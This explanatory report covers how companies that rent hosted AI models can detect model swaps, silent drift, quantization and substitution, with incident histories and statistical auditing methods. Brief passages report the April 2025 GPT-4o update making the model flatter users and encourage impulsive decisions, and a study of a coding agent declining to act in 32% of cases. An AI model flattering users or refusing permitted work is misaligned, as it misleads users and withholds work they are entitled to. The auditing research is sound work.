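# What downstream deployers can verify about a model they swap in

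## What a deployer swaps and what it can observe

Many companies sell products that run on a foundation model, a large AI model that another company trained for general use. These companies are called deployers. The provider serves the model to the deployer and may be the developer that trained it, a cloud host, or a relay, which resells access to other companies' models. The deployer's software sends text to an endpoint, a network address that answers requests under a stated model name, and gets text back. The deployer usually has only black-box access, which means it can choose the inputs and read the outputs, but the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and the code that runs them stay with the provider. When something changes on the provider's side, the deployer has to infer what happened from the text it receives or rely on what the provider says.

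One example of a deployer is an online furniture shop with a customer-service assistant. The assistant looks up a customer's order and then answers the question, offers a refund or passes the case to a person. The shop wrote the instructions, the order-lookup tool and the tests, but it rents the model.

### Four ways the model can change

In a migration, the shop chooses when to move to a newer model or to a rival's, for quality or price. Changing the model's name in the code takes a minute, but the rest of the application may not work with the new model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports tool calls through only one of the company's two main text interfaces, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A shop that looked up orders through the other interface would have to rewrite that code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error when a request turns the model's thinking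 off and also asks for one of the top two effort levels. A company can also lose the work it put into the old model. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) quotes Ren Zhang of PayPal, whose company now does less fine-tuning (extra training on a company's own examples) because the team has to repeat it for each new model.

When a provider retires a model, the deployer has to do the same work without having chosen to switch. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, lists a shutdown date of December 1, 2026 for three image models and suggests a successor. After the shutdown, nobody outside the company can query the old model, so a deployer that hasn't saved the old model's answers has nothing to compare the successor with.

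Drift is a change in a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. A shop whose customers send photographs of scratched tables would welcome the repair, but would have to read the changelog to know about it.

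The last kind of change applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. The shop can keep the model and move to a cheaper host, but the new host may run different software or use quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. It may also serve a different model under the same name for some or all requests, which is called substitution.

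The best recent figures on how often companies swap models come from an October 2026 survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past 12 months while keeping the application around it, and 47% said yes (Marshall). Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the model change itself, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55%. The remaining 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the original model.

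These are respondents' own judgements of performance. The survey did not cover which parts needed rework or why companies swapped, so the total combines forced retirements with free choices. The sample is probably small. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* reports that 162 enterprises named a primary platform for their AI agents in the August wave of the same survey series (Marshall, 2026). If October drew a similar number, only about 76 people answered the follow-up questions, and the 45% has a sampling error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes the samples for its June surveys as self-selected. The figure therefore supports little more than the claim that somewhere between a third and a half of swaps go badly at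 first, and it excludes drift that nobody noticed.

Traffic data suggest a faster pace. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a model half-life of six weeks, based on figures from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. The figures come from a single vendor, and a few heavy users who switch to every new release could account for much of the traffic.

### Three questions that have different answers

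The shop might want to know whether the model behind the endpoint is the one named. It might want to know whether the behaviour has changed since it last looked. Or it might want to know whether a different model could do the same job. It is easy to run these together, because in the ordinary case (right model, same behaviour, happy customers) one check seems to settle all of them. Other cases pull them apart:

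- A relay serves a smaller model under the name of a larger one, and most customers only ask where their parcel is. The model is the wrong one. The job still gets done, and the shop's transcripts may look no different. The shop is paying for something it does not get, though, and may find out when a difficult complaint comes in.
- The provider repairs image handling under the same name. The model is the one named, its behaviour has changed, and it does the job better.
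- The shop migrates to a rival's model. Everyone knows it is a different model, and its wording will certainly differ. A test for identical behaviour would fail at once and tell the shop nothing about whether customers get the right refunds.
- The shop starts selling in Germany. The model and its behaviour are exactly as they were last month, and the assistant may no longer be good enough.

A check that works well for one of these questions can therefore be useless for another.

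### The parts behind an endpoint

The name in a request stands for a stack of components, and the deployer of a hosted model sees very little of it.

| Part | What it does | What the deployer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into scores for the next piece of text | The name the provider gives them |
| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the hardware stores the weights | Nothing, unless the host publishes it |
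| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of the customer's message | Its own text, but not text that the provider adds |
| Sampling settings | Control how the software picks from the scores | The values it sends, but not whether the host applies them |
| Router | Chooses which model or server handles a request | At most a model name in the response |
| Safety classifiers | Screen inputs and outputs | Refusals and stopped answers |
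| Serving software | Runs the computation and groups requests together | Speed, and sometimes a service tier |

A provider can keep a model's weights fixed and still change the software that serves the model. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to fixed weights for each model ID but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. If a stable model starts to act differently, Anthropic says such an update is the most likely cause. OpenAI reports in its *Changelog* that in February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its serving software, without changing the weights. Unchanged weights do not establish that every answer stayed the same.

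Intermediaries between the deployer and the model also affect what the deployer gets. Until June 22, 2026, the relay OpenRouter ignored one form of the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model works on a problem before answering, for Claude 4.6 and newer models. A customer could request high effort in that form, get a normal-looking answer from the right model, and never learn that the setting had no effect. Some deployers also let an intermediary choose the model. Varun Talwar, co-founder of Tetrate, a startup that sells automatic routing, said at a VentureBeat event covered by Marshall that some customers tell the company to "put whatever string you want" in the model field. The model's name hardly matters to these customers, who can check only whether the job gets done.

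### Snapshots, aliases and the name that comes back

A snapshot is a name tied to one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name the provider can point at a newer version. The two can look alike. On Anthropic's own interface, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its names with that generation. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change", and it switches aliases such as gemini-flash-latest to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI pointed its chat-latest alias at a new version in August, October and November 2026, and recommends other models for production use.

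The furniture shop can avoid one source of unexpected changes at no cost by using a snapshot name. It then depends on the provider to keep serving the same model under that name.

Most endpoints also return a model name. The response format in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* includes a field for the model used, and Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* has a similar one for the model version. If the provider is honest, the returned name may show when an alias has moved to a different model. The field is no protection against a dishonest provider, whose software can write anything there. For example, a relay can swap in a cheaper model and return the expensive one's name.

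OpenAI used to offer a more specific identifier, a short code called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI (2023) described as representing the backend configuration that the model runs with. It is different from the fingerprints researchers use to recognise a model, which are made of recorded answers. A new code meant that something in the backend had changed, but didn't show what had changed or whether it mattered. Requests to the same model name could also return different codes. A user of OpenAI's developer forum sent four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and got one code three times and another code once (*AI model fingerprints are not unique*). Even when the code, the request and the random seed all matched, OpenAI promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical". OpenAI now marks both the seed setting and the fingerprint field as deprecated.

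Token counts are a weaker clue. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes, and OpenAI returns the number in each request for billing. If the count for an unchanged request jumps, either the way of splitting text into tokens has changed or somebody has added text, but a steady count is little evidence that nothing has changed.

### Levels of access

A deployer that sees only text gets one sample per request of what the model might have written. This is the weakest and most common level. If the assistant offers a refund in 80% of its answers to a given borderline complaint, the shop needs about 400 answers to estimate that share to within four percentage points.

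Some endpoints return log probabilities with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens, so a value of −0.22 means about 80%. OpenAI's interface can return up to 20 candidates at each position, for models that support it. A deployer can get the probabilities for a single token choice from one request instead of estimating them from hundreds of samples, which makes small shifts much easier to detect. The newest models do not always offer log probabilities, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without them.

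A deployer is in the strongest position when it has a copy of the weights, which in practice means the model is open-weight. It can run the copy at a known precision and use it as a trusted reference to compare with a host's answers. It still sees only the host's outputs, so it has to infer from them what the host is running.

### Why identical requests get different answers

At each step a language model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

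p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats. *T* is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "refund" with a score of 2 and "exchange" with a score of 1. The software picks "refund" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks "refund". A related setting, top_p, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability.

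Many newer models don't let deployers set the temperature to zero, so deployers can't save answers at that setting and check later ones for differences. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature and top_p among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports.

Even where the setting exists, answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces most of the variation to rounding and server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and a change in batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The shop's request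 may therefore get slightly different scores on a busy afternoon than at night. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

Thinking Machines asked one open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens, and got 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. A different chip or software version can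 still change the result, so two honest hosts of the same weights may return different text.

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, warns that raising the limit on answer length generally makes responses less deterministic, even with a fixed seed.

### False alarms and power

In the Feynman experiment, the most common text came up 78 times in 1,000, so two answers drawn from that set match in full less than 8% of the time. A deployer that raised an alarm whenever two answers differed would raise a false alarm more than nine times in ten when the model had not changed. Comparing only the first 102 tokens would avoid false alarms on that prompt, but it would also miss any change that showed up later in the answer.

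A hypothesis test is a way to manage this trade-off. It assumes that nothing has changed, calculates how much variation to expect from chance, and flags a result that would be rare under that assumption. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an unchanged endpoint, and power is the probability of flagging a real difference.

Suppose the shop knows from long records that half of the assistant's replies to a certain question end with an offer of further help. It collects 100 new replies and raises the alarm if fewer than 40 or more than 60 end that way. If nothing has changed, a daily test will still raise the alarm about 3.5% of the time, or roughly once a month. If the true share has risen to 60%, the test will catch the change only 46% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the share is unchanged. With 400 replies and limits of 180 and 220, the false-alarm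 rate is about 4%, and the test catches the same rise about 98% of the time. The extra 300 replies cost money every time the shop runs the test, and neither version would detect a change that didn't affect the closing offer, such as refunds for customers who missed the deadline.

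## Recorded cases of models changing behind the same name

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 were convinced that the model had got worse since its release in March, and OpenAI denied having degraded it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured the changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, and later studies of drift use their paper as a starting point.

Earlier research on drift mostly covered commercial services that do simple classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. *How Did the Model Change?*, an earlier paper from the same group, looked for ways to estimate a shift in accuracy from few queries. Another proposal, Model ChangeLists, would list for customers the kinds of input on which an update had made a model better or worse. Customers can count the labels that changed in a classifier's output, but a language model can return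 the right answer in a form that the customer's software can't read, a problem that became a large part of the argument about GPT-4.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

OpenAI offered March and June snapshots of each model, so Chen and colleagues could test both on the same questions. They used eight tasks and set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce randomness.

| Task and measure | Test cases | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
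|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, % correct | 1,000 | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers, % correct | 500 | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions, % answered | 100 | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Opinion survey, % answered | 1,506 | 97.6 → 22.1 | 94.3 → 96.7 |
| Questions that need several lookups, % correct | 7,405 | 1.2 → 37.8 | 22.8 → 14.0 |
| Programs that run as returned, % | 50 | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
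| US medical licensing exam, % correct | 340 | 86.6 → 82.1 | 54.3 → 54.7 |
| Visual puzzles, % correct | 467 | 24.6 → 27.2 | 10.9 → 14.3 |

GPT-4 got worse at both number tasks while GPT-3.5 improved, and the exam scores barely changed. Chance doesn't explain the larger changes. Between the March and June versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed, compared with only 2.8% when the March version was run twice and 7.0% when the June version was.

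Much of GPT-4's drop on the number tasks came from the June version no longer following the prompts' instruction to think step by step. On the prime question, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote 4, about the length of "[No]". Chen and colleagues then tested both versions without the instruction, which had tripled the March version's score on happy numbers (numbers that lead to 1 if one keeps replacing them with the sum of their squared digits). The March version got 27% of these questions right and the June version got 32%, so the June version was no worse without the instruction.

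### Whether GPT-4 got worse

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, objected to the first version of the paper. Its prime-number test asked about 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, but a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had shifted the other way. In most cases, none of the versions did the divisions needed to check. The March version of GPT-4 would list the primes to divide by, then give an answer without doing the divisions. On this account, GPT-4's default guess had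 changed, but it was as bad at the task as before.

The first version of the paper also counted a program as a failure if the answer contained anything besides the program. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which help a web page display the code but stop it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test did not check whether the code itself was correct, so the newer model lost points for formatting that was meant to be helpful.

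They also argued more generally that a model's capabilities should stay roughly constant while its behaviour changes. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models, so developers don't repeat it. Fine-tuning is inexpensive and developers do it regularly, and it changes which of those capabilities appear in response to a given prompt. Nothing in the paper contradicted this argument.

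Chen and colleagues addressed both complaints in the final version of the paper, the source of the table above. After they stripped out the formatting, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. They also added 500 composite numbers to the primality test. Accuracy still fell, though by less than before, and the June version classified nearly 99% of all the numbers as composite.

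Their breakdown implies that the March version got about 70% of the composites right, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, probably because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Apparently, the March version could find an easy factor when it wrote out its steps, and guessed when a number had none.

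So the paper is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed in ways that break software, but poor evidence that the model lost ability. If the furniture shop's program expects a bare refund amount and gets the right amount wrapped in formatting marks, it can't issue the refund. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the change in behaviour, and wrote that it is little comfort to a user that a capability still exists if it now needs a different prompt. Staying on the March snapshot would have prevented the problem, though at the time OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months.

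The size of the drift also depends on the tasks tested. Chen and colleagues report that ChatLog, a project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, found that most shifts on common benchmarks were under 5%.

### Whether a snapshot stays the same

OpenAI meant its March and June snapshots to differ. Drift within a single snapshot would be worse for a deployer, whose main defence against model changes is pinning the snapshot name.

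*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes the most careful test so far, in which a model reads a startup pitch and a founder's profile and decides how much to invest. The founders differ only in their names, pronouns and universities. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on September 14, 2025, and repeated them exactly a year later with byte-identical prompts. The advantage of an elite university shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the advantage of a French name over a white American one fell from 0.30 to nothing. A joint test of nine such effects gives p = 0.005, so a difference this large would be rare if nothing had changed.

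But the study used only 36 founder names, and when the results are analysed by name, none of the nine effects tested is significant after correction for multiple testing. The 2025 run also didn't record the model name that OpenAI returned. A third run, five weeks after the second, showed no detectable difference from it, which supports a real change. Facchini concludes only that the answers under this name changed, because one can't tell from the outputs whether OpenAI altered the serving software or replaced the model.

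Results for other models in the same study show that a single run per date can easily mislead. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the elite-university effect rose from 0.27 in the first half of one run to 0.42 in the second. If a researcher had collected those halves a year apart, they might have reported the difference as drift.

Evidence from other pinned models is mixed. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) reports no significant change in gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 between spring and August 2026 on 164 programming tasks. But the model already solved 93% of these tasks, and a pass-or-fail score would miss a change in style. Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents drift under an unchanged model identifier.

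Some reports infer silent changes from results that have other possible explanations. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated an adapting AI agent. The evaluator's measured influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. The zeros could also come from a small change in output format that the researchers' software failed to read, which would be a much smaller kind of drift, or from a fault on the researchers' side. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a hint of silent infrastructure changes, but ordinary sampling could produce the same result.

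Changes behind an alias are less open to dispute, because the provider is free to point the alias at a different model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, took part in a web forum on building computers. The agent declined to act in 32% of cases under the default "opus" alias, against 7–11% when the model version was pinned. The paper attributes most of this gap to the instructions and tools around the model, but the pinned version ran in the same agent, so the alias may account for more of the gap than the paper suggests.

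Chatbots that search the web can also give different answers when web content changes. In the weeks before the US midterms of November 2026, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how chatbots scored a president's actions. After 25 days, the scores from four of the chatbot configurations had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated them from other models on the same day. News and model updates could both have contributed, and pinning the model would not prevent changes caused by news.

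### Incidents that providers have explained

The best evidence of why a model changed is what its provider publishes after something goes wrong. Providers tend to publish these explanations when many users have complained, so the record leaves out faults that few people noticed. Outsiders also can't check the explanations. The table sorts the main cases by the part that changed.

| Part that changed | Case | Duration | Would a snapshot name have prevented it? | Could a deployer have told the cause from outside? |
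|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | April 24–29, 2025 | Yes, for software that can choose a snapshot | No, only that the tone had changed |
| Weights | Requests for gemini-3.7-flash go to gemini-3.8-flash | From October 8, 2026 | No, the name already included a version | Yes, from Google's documentation |
| Routing | Claude Sonnet 4 requests reach the wrong servers | August 5 to September 2025 | No | No |
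| Serving configuration | Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | No | In part, from the odd symptom |
| Precision and token selection | Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably others | August 25 to September 2025 | No | No |
| System prompt | Grok on X | Several hours in May 2025, 16 hours in July | No | In part, from off-topic answers |
| Default settings, software and prompt | Claude Code | March 4 to April 20, 2026 | No | In part, by calling the model directly |

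**Weights.** The GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several training changes that had each looked like an improvement, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but automated tests and a small user trial looked good, and the company launched the update. Two days of monitoring, which included user feedback, convinced it that the model's behavior was a problem. It edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the old version. In the meantime the new prompt ran on top of the new weights, so a customer who saw the answers improve on Monday couldn't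 have known whether the prompt or the weights were responsible.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. In the first, the company's router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had persistent problems while others noticed none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The share of affected requests also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

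If a deployer had sent 100 independent test requests a day at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, none would have reached the wrong servers on about 45% of days. Even a misrouted request might have received a good answer.

**Serving software and precision.** The second fault was a configuration error on one type of chip, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third fault involved numerical precision. Claude's software computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but a compiler converted some of the steps to 32 bits, so different steps could disagree about which token was the most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped altogether. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens.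 Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on batch size and on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and warned that this fix might itself slightly change which tokens the model considers.

Anthropic's tests did not detect any of these faults at first, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company found them through user reports. A year earlier, Jason Clinton of Anthropic had answered similar complaints about Claude 3 by pointing out that every server loads the same unchanging model file. "We don’t see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The 2025 faults arose in the software around that file and did not change the file itself.

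**Prompts and settings.** On May 14, 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process and changed the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on X. For several hours, until users noticed, Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa (heise online, *Manipulation of the system prompt*). xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Despite these measures, a code update elsewhere in the system restored old instructions in July, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that 16 hours passed between the update and the shutdown. In both cases xAI blamed the instructions rather than the model, so an unchanged model version would have behaved just as badly.

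The 2026 case is closer to the furniture shop's situation because it also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes. On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster. On March 26 it released a feature that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but the feature kept deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the score on one of the company's coding evaluations by 3%. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with that instruction. Again users complained first, and Anthropic had trouble telling their reports from the usual complaints.

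Customers who called the models directly saw none of these changes. If a company using the toolkit had sent the same task straight to the model and it had worked, the company could have concluded that the fault was in the software in between. Comparing hosts would have helped in a similar way with two of the three faults in 2025, which didn't affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud. A difference would have pointed to Anthropic's own servers, though not to a compiler. The comparison would have taken many requests, since most answers were fine, and the deployer would have needed an account with a second host before the faults began.

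## Testing whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text

Two hosts of the same model rarely return identical text, even at temperature zero. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions at that setting to commercial hosts of two open-weight models, and no answer was identical to the one from their own copy of the model.

A comparison of two endpoints has to cover the full range of answers each one gives and how often it gives them. The tester collects answers from both endpoints and uses a two-sample test to assess whether a single distribution could plausibly have produced both sets.

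### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test of this kind that needs only text. It compares the endpoint with a reference, for example a copy of the published weights on the tester's own hardware, in four steps:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, each 100 characters long, and asked the model to continue the paragraph.
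2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, with the same settings. With 25 prompts, that makes 250 answers from each side.
3. A formula turns the two sets of answers into a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
4. The tester shuffles the answers to find out how large a distance chance alone would produce.

The MMD depends on a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. If *y* and *y′* are two answers from the reference, and *z* and *z′* are two answers from the endpoint, then

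MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E stands for the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how much each side's answers resemble one another, and the last measures how much they resemble the other side's. If both sides draw from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose the furniture shop asks for a one-token answer. The reference returns "refund" with probability 0.7 and "exchange" with probability 0.3, while the endpoint returns each with probability 0.5. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. A reference answer and an endpoint answer match with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The distance is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. With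 this kernel, the MMD is the squared distance between the two lists of frequencies, which here is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this equivalence to compare how models choose between tools.

Exact matching doesn't work for longer answers, because hardly any two are identical. Gao and colleagues instead use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "Your refund is on its way" and "Your refund has been sent" score 2. On the Wikipedia prompts, the Hamming kernel detected 4-bit quantization of a Llama model in 93% of trials, compared with 5% for the exact-match kernel.

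The Hamming kernel can miss a difference completely, however, because it ignores which tokens occur together. Suppose a working model answers "Yes, refunded" half the time and "No, declined" the other half, while a broken one answers "Yes, declined" half the time and "No, refunded" the other half. Both models produce each word equally often at each position, so the distance between them is zero.

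Even two samples from the same model usually lie some distance apart. To estimate how much distance chance alone produces, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and calculates the distance between those sets, repeating the process, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original one. If 12 of the 1,000 splits do, p = 0.012, and a tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate flags the endpoint.

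### What the test detected in 2024

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of five models. The alterations were quantization and watermarking, which adds a statistical pattern to a model's word choice so that a host can later recognise its own text. The test had much less power against a 16-bit copy of a 32-bit reference model.

Detection rates varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 70B in every trial but of Llama-3.1 8B in only 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate. Detection also depended on the prompts. For one Llama model, the test detected 8-bit quantization 11% of the time with English prompts and every time with French or Spanish ones. A deployer that tests with its own customers' questions learns about the text its customers see, but those questions may not be the ones most sensitive to a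 change. Border inputs, prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two tokens, can be far more sensitive. Collecting more answers also helps. When Gao and colleagues compared texts character by character, which is harder, going from 10 to 50 answers per prompt raised detection of 8-bit quantization from 30% to 96%.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from the summer of 2024 on 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its output differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

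The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but that doesn't mean Perplexity had swapped the model. Perplexity's answers varied unusually little. In three sample continuations of a text about a book, they gave the same publisher and year each time, while the reference answers varied. A lower temperature would also reduce variation, and in a separate experiment the test detected a wrong temperature in 97% to 100% of trials.

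A pass can also mislead. Gao and colleagues ran the same audit on altered copies of the models, which shows what it would have caught:

| Version tested | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 100% flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Watermark | 12% | 45% | 50% | 6% |
| Unaltered, 32-bit | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

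So a host could have served the small models at 8 bits with little risk of failing. Together AI, which disclosed at the time that it used quantization, passed on all four models. The paper states that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no host saw the results before publication.

A host that replaces the model for only some requests is even harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit model into answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit model, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an endpoint that served only the original.

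### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Model Equality Testing sends the same odd prompts repeatedly, so a dishonest host could recognise them and answer with the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from users' real conversations with ChatGPT.

For each of 100 prompts, the test collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from a local copy of the model. Each token in an answer gets a rank, which is its place in the local copy's list of likely next tokens. The copy's first choice has rank 1, and its fifth choice has rank 5. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unexpected words scores high. The test then places the endpoint's answer among the 100 local ones by score, breaking ties at random. If 30 local answers score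 lower, its position is 0.30.

If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so over many prompts the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model tends to produce words to which the local copy assigns low probability, which pushes the positions towards 1. A lower temperature pushes them towards 0.

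To measure how uneven the positions are, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic. They sort the *n* positions from lowest to highest and compare each one, r_i, with the place it would have if the spacing were perfect:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i]²

With four prompts, the ideal positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Observed positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of 0.02. Positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

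Zhu and colleagues compared their test with Model Equality Testing, with the same number of requests for each. They measured average power as the share of replaced answers rose from zero to 100%.

- For 4-bit quantization of three small models, the rank test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and the older test between 0.21 and 0.63.
- For 8-bit quantization, neither test got above 0.16.
- For hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety training, the rank test averaged 0.86 or more, and the older test 0.75 to 0.82.

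The rank test is therefore somewhat better overall, but has the same weakness for mild quantization.

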